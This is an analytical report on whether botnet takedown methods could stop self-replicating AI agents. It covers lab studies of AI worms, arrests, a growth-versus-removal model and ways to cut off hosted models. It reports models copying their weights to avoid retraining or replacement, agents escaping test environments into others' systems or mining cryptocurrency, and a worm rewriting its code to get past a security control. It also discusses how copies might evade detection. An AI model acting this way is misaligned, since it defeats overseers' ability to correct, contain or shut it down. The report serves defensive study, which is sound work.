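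Air and colleagues accept this limitation but reply that their main contribution concerns what happens after a break-in, and that the hacking skills of AI models are improving separately. Guan and colleagues say they were testing whether the worm could reason about realistic flaws, and they chose types that attackers commonly exploit. These are good reasons to think the experiments are meaningful, but not evidence of how fast a worm would spread where most machines are secure. Guan and colleagues' worm sometimes hallucinated flaws, an error that would waste much more time on such a network.

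Kurtzer is right that Anthropic did not demonstrate a small model spreading across household devices, but Zhou and Freeman did not claim that it had, and they reported the small models' failures. Anthropic does have a commercial reason to stress the dangers of models that anyone can download, since it sells access to closed ones. Missing passwords are more realistic for cheap devices than for company servers, as the size of botnets like Kimwolf suggests.

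Neither Palisade's targets nor the simulated company network had security software looking for intruders, which is a more serious problem for drawing lessons about takedowns. Guan and colleagues also left out features that would have helped their worm hide, so a criminal's version might be harder to detect. Nobody tried to remove the copies, so neither experiment measured how long a copy would last against defenders. This matters because a worm dies out if defenders remove its copies faster than it makes new ones.

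Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* (2026) reports that experts think copying a large model's files across a monitored company network would probably look suspicious. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B would occupy a one-gigabit-per-second connection for about 16 minutes, or a 100-megabit-per-second connection for more than two and a half hours.

Air and colleagues agree that defenders could notice the transfer, the heavy GPU use and the scanning for targets. But they note that companies working with AI routinely move models around, and that the agents in their study did not always use the same method. Some downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, which the researchers had not suggested. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, whereas companies typically take ten days to detect an intrusion.

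The ten-day figure includes many human attackers who try to stay hidden, so it isn't a fair comparison. A careless agent would probably be easier to spot, and a company that doesn't use AI has little reason to ignore a 119-gigabyte transfer. At home, though, few people monitor their TV box's traffic. A smaller model also has less data to move, so watching for large transfers will become less effective as small models improve.

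Critics also stress that the models copied themselves because researchers told them to. Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, told Live Science that criminals who use AI to speed up familiar attacks are a more realistic concern than a model roaming the internet. He is probably right for now, but a criminal could also tell a model to copy itself.

The evidence on whether models try to copy themselves without such an instruction is mixed. Air and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, although its measure of models' ability to self-copy rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. They also cite an experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues, who trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. When given an opportunity, the model then copied out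 its weights in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control group. The situation was artificial, but the experiment shows that a model can attempt to copy itself without a direct order.

### Cases outside the laboratory

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a self-sustaining AI agent outside a laboratory. A self-sustaining agent keeps itself running on captured machines without help from a person or an AI company.

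AI agents have broken into real systems. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026, Anthropic searched the records of its own security tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Anthropic's summary does not mention any model copying itself. Live Science describes an experimental agent, developed by researchers linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, that left its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission.

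These incidents show that agents can get out of a test environment and into other people's computers, or use computing power for purposes nobody approved. But OpenAI and Anthropic could still stop their agents by shutting down the models on their own servers. No criminal is confirmed to have released a self-sustaining agent. The criminal who used an AI agent to move a small botnet's control server in six minutes was still directing it.

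The lack of confirmed cases is only moderately reassuring. A worm that ran an open-weight model would not show up in any AI company's account records, and investigators might at first mistake it for ordinary malware or a human intruder. But a worm that spread as widely as Conficker would reach many monitored networks and security researchers' decoy machines, so it would be hard to miss for long. A small number of copies on a few poorly monitored servers could escape notice much more easily.

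## How much depends on arresting the operators, and what if there are none?

Police seldom catch the people who run botnets. Arnold (2026), in *Botnet Spotlight*, repeats an old saying among defenders that takedowns without arrests merely produce smarter criminals. Ife and colleagues reason that operators who escape prosecution can rebuild and make the next takedown harder. If only arrests make takedowns last, it would be very hard to permanently stop an AI agent that has no operator. The evidence from botnets only partly supports the saying.

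### What an arrest takes away

An arrest removes somebody who knows how to build and run a botnet, and may give police the private key used to sign its orders. Removing that person matters because people who build one botnet often build another. According to the US Department of Justice's *United States v. Peter Levashov*, Levashov controlled the Storm, Waledac and Kelihos botnets during a career that began in the late 1990s. The creators of Mirai, a 2016 botnet of cameras, routers and video recorders, infected more than 100,000 other devices for a click-fraud scheme within months of leaving Mirai.

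Suspects can also help with other cases. The US Department of Justice's *Hackers’ Cooperation with FBI Leads to Substantial Assistance* describes the 2018 sentences of Mirai's creators, Paras Jha, Josiah White and Dalton Norman. Each received five years' probation and 2,500 hours of community service, and had to keep helping the FBI. Prosecutors said the men had contributed substantially to several complex investigations. Prosecutors had a reason to overstate this help, since they had to defend such light sentences, but people who had built a botnet of hundreds of thousands of devices probably did have useful knowledge.

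Malware services also depend on trust between people who have often never met. After an arrest, a suspect's partners cannot know what he has told the police or which of their messages the police have read, and some may leave for that reason alone.

It is harder to show that arrests deter others. Vu and colleagues suggest that individual arrests may do little in a large criminal market because they help the suspect's competitors. Police in the United States and Britain arrested seven people during the booter seizures of December 2022, and 23 of the 48 seized sites did not return. Unless the suspects each ran several sites, the operators of most of those 23 were still free. The arrests may have frightened them, but the seizures may have done so too.

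### Kelihos, VenomRAT and Latrodectus

The Kelihos spam botnet is the best evidence that arrests matter. It appeared in late 2010, shortly after defenders dismantled Waledac. The US dismantled Kelihos after an arrest, but its operators had rebuilt it after each earlier takedown, including one in 2012 that cut off more than 110,000 machines, according to Silicon UK's *US Dismantles Kelihos Botnet After ‘Spam Kingpin’ Arrest*. By 2017 it was in its fifth generation.

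Spanish police arrested Levashov in Barcelona on 7 April 2017. Three days later, U.S. authorities announced that they were dismantling the Kelihos botnet. CrowdStrike's *Inside the Takedown of ZOMBIE SPIDER and the Kelihos Botnet* (2017) reports that 50,541 of an estimated 50,000 to 75,000 infected machines soon contacted the defenders' sinkhole.

Kelihos does not appear to have returned. Defenders had sinkholed it before without lasting success, so Levashov's arrest is a likely reason for the different result. But the arrest and the sinkholing happened almost together, so nobody can separate their effects. The botnet was also only about half as large as in 2012, so there may have been less reason to rebuild it. Levashov pleaded guilty in 2018, and in 2021 a judge sentenced him to time served and three years of supervised release.

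Arnold's own evidence comes from Operation Endgame. In May 2025, police disrupted Latrodectus, a program that installs other malware, but it was back by the end of the year. In November they acted against VenomRAT, which lets criminals control infected computers remotely. ThePrint reports that on 3 November police in Athens had arrested an Albanian man who had allegedly created VenomRAT and sold it since 2020. Arnold thought this arrest would probably cause a lasting decline in VenomRAT.

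Spamhaus, the organisation for which Arnold writes, counts the control servers that each kind of malware uses. In its *Botnet Threat Update* for the second half of 2025, Spamhaus hoped that VenomRAT would leave its list of the 20 most common families. It was less confident about Rhadamanthys, a password stealer that police had targeted in the same operation without arresting anybody. The update for the first half of 2026 showed nearly the opposite.

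| Malware | Arrest | Control servers, July–December 2025 | Control servers, January–June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VenomRAT | Alleged developer | 185 | 113 | −39% |
| Latrodectus | None, by Arnold's account | 370 | 65 or fewer | At least −82% |
| Rhadamanthys | None in the November operation | 604 | 65 or fewer | At least −89% |
| All botnets | | 21,425 | 14,952 | −30% |

Latrodectus and Rhadamanthys dropped off the list, whose lowest-ranked program had 65 servers. VenomRAT stayed in 17th place and declined only slightly more than the overall total. QuasarRAT fell by 51% and XWorm by 66%, both more than VenomRAT, though these similar programs were not named targets of the November operation.

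One explanation is that VenomRAT was a product, so customers who already had a copy could probably keep using it after its seller's arrest. The figures also count servers, not infected machines, and cover only six months. Latrodectus faded more than seven months after police acted against it, so its customers may have left for reasons unrelated to the takedown. Still, these three cases no longer support the contrast Arnold drew in January.

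Comparing takedowns with and without arrests can also be misleading. Police caught Levashov in Spain and the VenomRAT suspect in Greece. Operators who never leave a country that protects them are harder to arrest, and that protection also helps them rebuild. Botnets may therefore return more often when nobody is arrested, even if arrests themselves make little difference.

### Mirai outlived its creators' arrest

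Mirai's creators published its source code at the end of September 2016, more than a year before they pleaded guilty. Within days, several Mirai botnets were competing for the same vulnerable devices, according to Krebs on Security (2017). By then, finding the three creators could not have stopped Mirai, because other criminals could run it without them.

The prospect of arrest helped to spread the malware, because Jha published the code partly out of fear of the police. According to his plea agreement, as quoted by Sophos, he wanted "plausible deniability" if investigators found the code on his computers. Possessing it would prove less if many other people had it too.

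Almost ten years after Mirai's code was published, criminals were still adapting it to attack more kinds of device. In April 2026, SecurityWeek reported that a Mirai botnet was exploiting a flaw in discontinued D-Link routers. Mirai was still the twelfth most common malware family on Spamhaus's list in the first half of 2026, with 254 control servers.

Gameover Zeus shows that a botnet can stay down while its alleged leader is free. Evgeniy Bogachev fought the 2014 takeover, so he evidently wanted to keep the botnet, but it did not recover.

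How much an arrest achieves seems to depend on how much one person controls. Levashov ran Kelihos and had rebuilt it repeatedly, so arresting him removed the person most likely to rebuild it again. The banking malware Dridex had several operators, and it grew after police arrested one of them. Mirai's code had been published, and no arrest could undo that. A thorough technical takedown can sometimes succeed without an arrest, as it did with Gameover Zeus.

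### Naming an operator whom police cannot reach

When police cannot arrest an operator, they can try to ruin his reputation. Their largest attempt so far targeted LockBit, a service that rented ransomware to other criminals, called affiliates. LockBit also ran a leak site, where it published data stolen from victims who refused to pay.

In February 2024, Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA), the FBI and police from other countries took over LockBit's servers. SC Media's *Operation Cronos dismantled LockBit ransomware group by undermining affiliate trust* (2026) describes how the police used LockBit's leak site to expose affiliates it had promised to keep anonymous. In May, the authorities named a Russian, Dmitry Khoroshev, as LockBit's administrator. He had offered $10 million to anyone who could identify him. Britain, the United States and Australia froze his assets and banned him from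 travelling to their countries.

The National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned* also listed LockBit's broken promises. LockBit did not routinely delete stolen data after victims paid, and some of the decryption tools it sold them did not work. After an affiliate attacked a children's hospital in December 2022, LockBit apologised and said it had expelled the attacker, but the attacker remained an affiliate and built 127 more attacks. The agency warned criminals that joining was a bad investment, since up to 114 of the 194 affiliates appeared never to have received a ransom.

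By May 2024, the agency counted 69 active affiliates and reported that monthly LockBit attacks in Britain had fallen by 73%. The drop from 194 affiliates to 69 probably exaggerates the effect, because the 194 appears to include everyone who had used the service over a much longer period. The fall in attacks is better evidence, but it covers less than three months, and the agency was judging its own operation. According to Computer Weekly, Don Smith of the security company Secureworks agreed that the psychological part had been "extremely effective".

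LockBit nevertheless continued. In 2025, somebody broke into its systems and leaked its records. According to Arete, a company that helps ransomware victims, the records listed 75 people with access to the affiliate panel and included 4,442 messages from negotiations with victims, dated December 2024 to April 2025. In September 2025, LockBit launched a new version of its ransomware and asked new affiliates for a deposit of about $500.

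Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware* (2026) reports that LockBit listed 163 victims in the first quarter of 2026, up from 79 in the previous quarter. Only three groups listed more. Check Point cautions that some of these claims may be recycled or invented. The caution is justified, because LockBit padded its site with old victims in 2024. RansomLook's *Lockbit5* page, which tracks the group's posts, showed that LockBit was still active on 22 August 2026, with 18 posts in 30 days.

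LockBit lost its dominance after the takedown but was still active in early 2026, so SC Media's claim that the operation dismantled it is too strong. Its share of all victims on ransomware leak sites fell from 20–30% before the takedown to less than 8% in early 2026, when it had 163 victims.

It is hard to say how much of this decline came from naming Khoroshev, because police had also seized LockBit's servers and later arrested several people, including an alleged developer who was on holiday outside Russia (Sophos, *Operation Cronos continues*). Sanctions may have had a separate effect, because a victim who pays a sanctioned person risks breaking U.S. law. Arete expects this risk to discourage payments for as long as the group uses the LockBit name.

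The case of Devman, a smaller ransomware operation, hints that naming an operator can work quickly. Interpol put Devman's operator on its wanted list in January 2026, and all three of the group's leak sites were offline by early February. Check Point does not establish that the listing caused the closure.

Neither approach has reduced ransomware as a whole. Leak sites listed 977 victims in the first quarter of 2024 and 2,122 in the first quarter of 2026. Check Point explains that affiliates scatter after police action and join groups that escaped it. Distrust can also produce new competitors. One experienced affiliate, who had once worked with LockBit, left a rival service, Qilin, in a dispute over about $48,000 in unpaid commission. He founded The Gentlemen, a group that listed 166 victims in early 2026, three more than LockBit.

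The American share of LockBit's victims also fell, from more than half to 21% in early 2026, while the shares from Italy, Brazil and Turkey grew. Check Point suspects that the group now avoids the countries whose police pursue it most actively, though it may instead have recruited affiliates elsewhere. If the change was deliberate, police pressure protected some countries partly by shifting attacks to others.

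### Inference: when a person uses or releases an AI agent

There is no publicly known takedown of a self-sustaining AI agent, so we have to infer from botnets and laboratory tests what arrests would achieve against one.

Arresting a criminal who uses AI as a tool should work almost as well as arresting botnet operators did in the past. When an AI agent moved a small botnet's control server in six minutes, the criminal using it still chose the goal and had to shut down the old server himself. Without him, the agent would probably have stopped. His session logs also recorded his instructions, which would be useful evidence in court. But arresting him would not stop other criminals from using his instruction files, just as arresting Jha did not remove Mirai's code from circulation.

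If a person releases an AI worm, arresting them may not stop it. Conficker infections kept growing long after its creators' last known action, although Conficker could not change without them. A worm like the one Guan and colleagues built could also keep adapting while its creator was in prison.

Finding the creator could still help police prevent the release of an improved version and learn how the worm works. They might also obtain a command that stops it, if the creator had included one. A careful criminal might leave such a command out, since police used Coreflood's own stop command against that botnet. A worm released with a stop command might also lose it by rewriting its own code, as Guan and colleagues' worm sometimes did to get around a security control.

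The threat of arrest could also backfire, as it did with Mirai. An AI worm's creator who feared a police search might publish the software to make it harder to prove who had released the worm. Others could then launch their own versions. Arrests may therefore do more to discourage people from releasing AI worms than to stop worms already spreading.

### Inference: when the agent acts alone

If an agent escaped a test environment and began copying itself without instructions, police would have nobody to jail or question. Air and colleagues warn that there would be "no single off switch" for a growing population of agents that nobody owns. Every complete copy would have the agent's weights, which contain its skill. Capturing one copy would therefore leave the others just as capable, whereas arresting Levashov removed knowledge that Kelihos depended on.

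The methods used against LockBit would also have little effect on an agent with no operator. Khoroshev needed affiliates to trust him, and sanctions could threaten the money he had earned. An agent that works only with its own copies does not need a reputation among criminals. The prospect of punishment would affect it only if its training had given it some reason to avoid punishment.

Defenders could still get some of the information an arrest provides by capturing a copy of the agent. The copy would include the model, its instructions and perhaps notes about what it had done. Researchers could run it many times on an isolated network and observe how it reacted to different defences. The results would be less useful if other copies had changed their methods since the capture.

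The lack of an operator could also help defenders. Levashov and Emotet's operators were outside their botnets, so they could start again after losing every infected machine. An agent acting alone has no such person behind it, so if defenders removed every copy, including stored backups, nobody would be left to rebuild that population. Somebody could still start a new one if the model's weights were public, but that would require a new decision or another escape.

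An agent also might not try to recover from a takedown. Emotet's operators returned because ransomware gangs would pay for access to victims. An agent does not need to make a profit, and Air and colleagues acknowledge that current systems may not have a persistent motivation to copy themselves. An agent that copied itself only to complete a task might stop once the task was finished.

But an agent could have other reasons to keep going. Air and colleagues point out that AI companies train models to pursue goals over longer periods, and that an agent is more likely to achieve almost any long-term goal if it survives and controls more resources. In one study they cite, Zhang and colleagues found that more than half of the models tested tried to copy themselves under operational pressure when they had access to a system for managing computers. In another, Meinke and colleagues found that leading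 models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after learning that developers would replace them.

The researchers arranged these situations, so the results do not show how often an agent would behave this way elsewhere, but they do show that relying on a lack of motive would be unwise. An agent with no profit motive might even be harder to deter, since making crime less profitable would not affect it.

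### Who would still be within reach

An agent also needs computers and electricity, and may need money or accounts. People and companies control most of these. If an agent rented servers, police could order the hosting companies to cut it off. If it paid people to open accounts or receive money, police could arrest those people. The developers who lost control of it could supply its technical details and might be legally responsible for the damage.

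Hosting companies can help contain botnets without any arrests. Arnold reports that the number of live botnet control servers fell by 76% at Huawei, 43% at Amazon and 41% at Google in the second half of 2025, which suggests that these companies had become better at dealing with abuse. He also thinks that most bulletproof hosting companies, which knowingly accept criminal customers, have their equipment in Western countries. Spamhaus's figures for the first half of 2026 fit this view. About 60% of the control servers Spamhaus found were in nine of the ten countries in the police taskforce against LockBit, although hosting companies sometimes falsify their locations.

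Some of those gains may only reflect servers moving elsewhere. Stark Industries, a hosting company that Spamhaus links to Russian operators, rose from outside the 20 worst networks to second place in early 2026, with 931 new control servers. An agent that could compare providers and open accounts quickly might move the same way.

Pressure on hosting companies would also do much less against an agent running on hacked machines, because the machines' owners would not know they were hosting it and no company would have a customer account to close. For now, the shortage of suitable hardware limits this option, but Air and colleagues suggest that a powerful model might get around the shortage by switching to a smaller model or training one to imitate itself. The law could still reach the people who build and host AI models, but the agent would then no longer depend on them.

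## How complete must a takedown be if the survivors can copy themselves?

Removing every copy of an agent that acts alone would end that population, but removing nearly every copy might achieve much less, because the survivors can copy themselves. We can roughly estimate the difference with a simple model.

### Copying against removal

Let $N(t)$ be the number of working copies on day $t$, and $N(0)$ the number at the start. Each copy makes new copies at an average rate of $b$ per day, and defenders remove copies at a rate of $r$ per day. Then

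$$
N(t) = N(0)\,e^{(b-r)t} .
$$

The number shrinks only if $r$ is greater than $b$. If defenders remove nothing, it doubles when $e^{bT} = 2$, so the doubling time $T$ gives the copying rate:

$$
b = \frac{\ln 2}{T} .
$$

Zhou and Freeman expect a worm on household devices to have a doubling time of days. The examples here assume three days, which makes $b$ about 0.23 per day. Without removals, 100 copies would become 126 in a day, so defenders would have to remove about 21% of the copies (26 of 126) every day to hold the number steady.

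Copies removed at rate $r$ survive for $1/r$ days on average, so the same condition means that the population shrinks only if the average copy lasts less than $T/\ln 2$, or 4.3 days. If defenders took ten days to find each copy, as companies typically do to detect an intrusion, the worm's population would keep growing even if they removed each copy immediately after finding it.

### What a single strike buys

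Suppose defenders strike once, a fraction $s$ of the copies survives, and nothing else changes. The population is back to its old size after

$$
T \log_2 (1/s) .
$$

The table applies this to two million devices, about the size of the Kimwolf botnet, with a doubling time of three days.

| Share removed | Devices left | Time until there are two million again |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 200,000 | 10 days |
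| 99% | 20,000 | 20 days |
| 99.9% | 2,000 | 30 days |
| All but one device | 1 | 63 days |

Removing the first 1.8 million devices delays recovery by ten days. Removing the next 180,000 adds another ten days, as does removing the 18,000 after that. Even a takedown that missed only one copy would delay recovery by just nine weeks, far less than the almost ten months that Emotet was gone.

Defenders who struck every $D$ days would have to remove at least $1 - 2^{-D/T}$ of the copies each time to stop the population from growing in the long run, which is 80% for weekly strikes and 99.9% for monthly ones. Trickbot lost 94% of its known servers. Strikes that removed the same share of copies would have to be repeated every 12 days. The first two rounds of Operation Endgame were a year apart.

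Steady removal between strikes helps a great deal. If defenders removed copies at half the rate at which they appeared, about 11% a day, every delay in the table would double. If they could remove 30% a day, two million copies would fall to one in about 16 weeks without a strike. A strike that first removed 99% would shorten this to 11 weeks. Daily removal would end the outbreak in both cases, but the strike would end it sooner and prevent harm in the meantime.

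The alternative is to remove every copy at once, which is realistic only while there are few. If each of $N$ copies independently survives with probability $s$, the chance that none survives is about $e^{-sN}$. A strike with a 99.9% chance of removing each copy would eliminate all of 100 copies about nine times in ten. Against two million copies, even a strike with a 99.9999% chance of removing each one would leave two on average, and would eliminate them all only about one time in seven.

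### Code Red and Slammer

The fastest worms on record had doubling times far shorter than three days. Code Red attacked Microsoft's web server software in July 2001, two weeks after Microsoft released a patch. The first version spread slowly because a mistake in its random number generator made every copy try the same internet addresses in the same order. On 19 July, a version appeared that differed only in how it started this generator. In *Code-Red*, Moore, Shannon and claffy counted more than 359,000 machines infected in under 14 hours, with over 2,000 new infections a minute at the peak.

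The worm stopped spreading at midnight because its author had programmed it to. It started again on 1 August and infected about 275,000 machines that day.

Slammer, which attacked Microsoft's database software on 25 January 2003, spread much faster than Code Red. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute, compared with every 37 minutes for Code Red. Slammer infected at least 75,000 machines and reached more than 90% of the vulnerable ones within ten minutes. Removing 90% of the copies early on would have delayed Code Red by about two hours and Slammer by 28 seconds.

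Many networks began blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour. This relieved the congestion but saved almost no machines, because nearly all the vulnerable ones were already infected. *Slammer Worm Dissection* (2003) concludes that the worm's speed ruled out any human response.

Slammer could spread this fast because the whole worm fit in one 404-byte packet, which an infected machine could send without waiting for a reply. The open-weight model that Air and colleagues' agents copied is about 300 million times larger than Slammer. A worm that has to carry such a model to each new machine cannot spread nearly as fast. But Guan and colleagues' worm did not need a model on every machine, so it could add weak devices faster than new copies of the model.

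### How early and how widely defenders must block a worm

Code Red led researchers to ask what it would take to contain such a worm by blocking its traffic. *Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2003) simulated a worm spreading among 360,000 vulnerable machines, with each infected machine trying ten random addresses a second. By the model above, infections would double about every 14 minutes, somewhat faster than with the real Code Red.

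The researchers compared two defences: blacklisting, which blocks all traffic from machines known to be infected, and content filtering, which blocks any message containing the worm's recognisable code, whoever sends it. They counted a defence as fully effective if it kept infections to 1% of the vulnerable machines after 24 hours in at least 95% of simulations. At first they assumed that every machine on the internet took part and received each warning at the same moment.

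Blacklisting had to react within 20 minutes of each infection, which is how long an infected machine needed on average to find one victim. If defenders blocked the machine sooner, it would usually infect no others. Filtering had to react within two hours of the first infection. It allowed more time because one description of the worm stopped every copy, while a blacklist needed a new entry for each infected machine.

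Moore and colleagues note that if every copy of a worm looked different, filtering would work no better than blacklisting. An AI worm that devises a new attack for each target would therefore take away much of filtering's advantage. Defenders would then have to find infected machines one by one, unless they could recognise something that stayed the same, such as the transfer of a particular model's weights.

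The researchers then simulated outbreaks in which only some networks filtered traffic. They used a map of the internet's more than 11,000 separately run networks and assumed content filtering with a two-hour reaction time. When the customers of three-quarters of these networks filtered traffic at their own borders, the worm still reached over 25% of vulnerable machines. Filtering by the largest internet providers worked better because most traffic passes through them. The top 20 could limit the worm to a minority of vulnerable machines, and the top 40 could limit it to less than 5%.

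Blocking did not stop faster worms. The 100 largest providers could block 99.7% of the routes between networks and 98.9% of those between individual machines, but a worm that tried 100 addresses a second still infected at least 18% of the vulnerable machines, however quickly the providers reacted. Without blocking, the number of infected machines would double about every minute and a half. With 1.1% of the routes between machines open, it would double roughly every two hours, or about 11 times in a day.

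The same leak would matter far less against a slow worm. A worm that normally doubles every three days would need about nine months to double if blocking stopped 98.9% of its attempts. This is the most encouraging result for defenders, but it holds only if they can recognise the worm's traffic. Providers also cannot filter attacks between two machines inside the same company or home. The simulated worms picked their targets at random, while an AI worm could look for routes that were still open.

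### What the simple model leaves out

The model assumes an endless supply of vulnerable machines. A real worm slows down as it uses them up, so the model overstates how quickly it would recover. A worm that lost 90% of its copies would need about 13 days to recover, instead of ten, if the two million devices were half of all the vulnerable ones, and about 20 days if they were 90% of them.

Patching reduces the supply further and lowers $b$, since more of the worm's attempts fail. For example, Staniford (2001) estimated in *CRv2 August 1st dynamics* that each machine infected with Code Red had infected about 1.8 others an hour in July but only 0.7 when the worm returned on 1 August, and inferred that fewer than half as many machines were vulnerable by then. That was probably too optimistic, because the August outbreak reached about three-quarters as many machines as the July one, and a survey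 by Moore and colleagues found that only 32% of the machines infected in July had been patched before the worm returned. Some internet providers were blocking the worm's traffic, which may explain the rest of the slowdown. A single patch would help less against an AI worm, which could try a different flaw.

Reinfection works against the defenders. Restarting a computer removed Code Red but left the flaw unpatched, and on 19 July the worm infected many machines while their owners were installing the patch. The model already counts a reinfected machine as a new copy. But if defenders clean machines without patching them, those machines also become targets again, so the worm never runs out of them. An AI worm that saved a machine's passwords might return to it faster than it could break into a new one.

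A strike looks more complete than it is when defenders cannot see some of the copies. If they remove 99.9% of the copies they know about, but 5% of all copies are hidden, the strike removes only about 95% of the total and delays the copies' regrowth by 13 days instead of 30. The hidden share can be much larger than 5%, as it was when Rossow and colleagues' crawler missed most of the larger Sality network. Machines infected with Slammer were detectable because they constantly attacked others. Moore and colleagues warn that a worm that stopped attacking after ten minutes could have stayed on more than 75,000 machines, many of which might never have been identified.

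A strike removes the copies that are easiest to find, so the next one would probably remove a smaller share, even if no copy understood what had happened. If the first removed 99% and the second only 90%, the copies left after the second would regain their earlier numbers in half the time. Agents that worked out how defenders had found the others could make later strikes even less complete. To avoid notice, though, they might have to scan less and move data slowly, which would slow their spread.

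Chance matters most when few copies exist, and it can help either the malware or the defenders. After four hours, the simulated worm in *Internet Quarantine* had infected 55% of vulnerable machines on average, but 80% or more in the worst 5% of simulations. Chance can also eliminate a small number of survivors. If defenders remove copies at half the rate at which new ones appear, a single survivor's descendants have an even chance of dying out. With ten survivors, the chance that all their lines die out is about one in a thousand.

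A shortage of targets and a good patch could stop a worm that would grow forever in the model. But against a worm that hides and can exploit many different flaws, defenders would probably need to aim higher than 21%, because they would have to remove more of the copies they can see to make up for the ones they can't.

### How much faster cleanup would have to be

In Asghari and colleagues' data, the number of machines infected with Conficker fell by 0.13% a day in the median country and by only about 0.2% a day in the fastest countries. If a worm doubled every three days, defenders would have to remove infections about 180 times as fast as the median country did to keep the number of infected machines steady.

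This comparison somewhat understates the Conficker cleanup. The worm was still infecting new machines, so the fall equals removals minus new infections, and the removal rate must have been higher than the fall suggests. Asghari and colleagues mention that reinfection was a major problem for some companies.

People act faster when a threat is in the news, but still not fast enough. Moore and colleagues report that closing the flaw on most of the machines affected by Code Red took 16 days, which works out to a little over 4% a day. The early cleanup of Gameover Zeus averaged just under 1% a day.

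Cleanup at 21% a day would therefore have to be automatic. With two million devices infected, defenders would have to clean more than 400,000 every day just to stop the number from growing. If they noticed the worm at 20,000 devices, they would need to clean about 4,000 a day.

Software companies can distribute fixes on this scale, as Microsoft did with its patch for the Conficker flaw. But Conficker turned off Windows updates and common antivirus programs on the machines it infected and blocked their access to security companies' websites. An automatic cleanup system would need to keep working on a machine the malware already controls and close the flaw as it removed the copy.

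The effectiveness of such a system would depend on the machines it could not reach. Suppose the system instantly removed every copy on 90% of vulnerable devices but never reached the other 10%, perhaps because their manufacturer had stopped issuing updates. If the worm chose targets at random, only one new copy in ten would last, and its doubling time would rise from three days to 30. Once the worm targeted only the devices without updates, it could double every three days again until it ran out of them.

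## Which takedown methods would work on AI agents?

Cleaning hundreds of thousands of devices a day would be so difficult that defenders would first look for something all the copies depend on. In most botnets that was a control server, but for an AI agent it would vary with who runs the model. Companies have already shut down agents that ran on the companies' own servers. Nobody is known to have taken down an agent running on captured machines, so any account of how each method would work against such an agent is conjecture based on botnets and a few laboratory tests.

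### When a company runs the model

An agent built on a closed model sends a request to the servers of the company that runs the model every time it chooses its next step. If the company refuses those requests, the agent stops, no matter how many machines the rest of its software has spread to. Operators can replace a seized control server within hours, but they cannot copy a model whose weights the company keeps private.

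Some malware already depends on a language model. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), mostly at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describe LAMEHUG, which Russian state-sponsored hackers used against Ukrainian targets in 2025. It queried a language model for attack commands while running, instead of having them built in. Whoever hosts the model can disable such malware by blocking its requests.

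In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to try to break into about 30 organisations. Anthropic believes the Chinese government sponsored the group and estimates that AI did 80–90% of the work. It banned the group's accounts as it identified them. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks of abusive users since February 2024. In 2026 it was using AI agents and human reviewers to look for misuse across accounts, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

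A ban closes an account, but its owner can still look for another model. In February 2026, researchers discovered an attack on the Mexican government and water utilities that used both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Mittelsteadt and colleagues warn that when attackers split their work like this, no single company sees enough of it to recognise the attack reliably.

OpenAI can stop its own research jobs much faster than it can investigate a customer. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026), the monitoring software sends Control Room the number of the job to stop, and when that job next requests output, the software running the model checks its permission and refuses. The delay comes from a cache that temporarily stores earlier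 permission checks.

If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the model stops answering research jobs. Botnet operators, by contrast, added backup channels so that losing a server would not stop their bots.

The 35 seconds begin only after someone decides to stop the job, so a faster switch would help little if people still took hours to decide. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training got limited internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring software noticed within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but about two and a half hours passed before OpenAI stopped the job. Microsoft had needed only slightly longer to find a new Trickbot server on someone else's network and have it disabled.

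In the Hugging Face break-in that July, OpenAI began its security response only after an internal service that the agents had misused became unstable and stopped. OpenAI has since begun monitoring all use of its frontier models during research. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes this monitoring and other layers of protection, including isolation from the internet during training.

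Control Room covers research jobs. OpenAI says its customer service runs on a more centralised system that already has its own way to take a model offline.

Shutting off the model also doesn't undo what the agent has already done. The passwords it stole are still compromised, and any ordinary malware it installed can keep running. Defenders would need the old methods to clean these up, and those should work about as well as before.

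### When the agent carries its own weights

If an agent runs an open-weight model on captured machines, no company can cut off its access to the model. Defenders would have to fall back on the methods they used against botnets, most of which relied on the fact that bots need commands.

Seizing domains and servers would still help if the agent's creator were directing it through them, but copies that could choose their own targets would carry on after losing contact. A seizure would do more damage if many machines relied on a shared model. In Guan and colleagues' worm design, the GPU machines that answer the other machines' queries are the closest thing to control servers. If defenders disconnected all of them, the remaining machines would have the worm's software but no model to direct it. This would resemble the attack on Sality's super peers, except that one surviving GPU machine could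 rebuild the network without an operator's help.

Zhou and Freeman point out that a worm could download its model weights from a public site each time instead of carrying them. The site could then refuse to serve that model, much as registries blocked Conficker's domains. One company could probably do this within hours, but it would inconvenience everyone who uses the model legitimately and would not affect copies of the worm that had already downloaded the weights.

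Sinkholing and poisoned peer lists worked because bots followed fixed rules about which machines to contact. An AI worm may have such rules too, since the harness around its model is ordinary software. Defenders who captured a copy could study the harness as they studied Sality. If it determined how copies of the worm found one another, defenders might be able to insert sinkholes among them. This method would be less reliable against a worm that can change its own harness.

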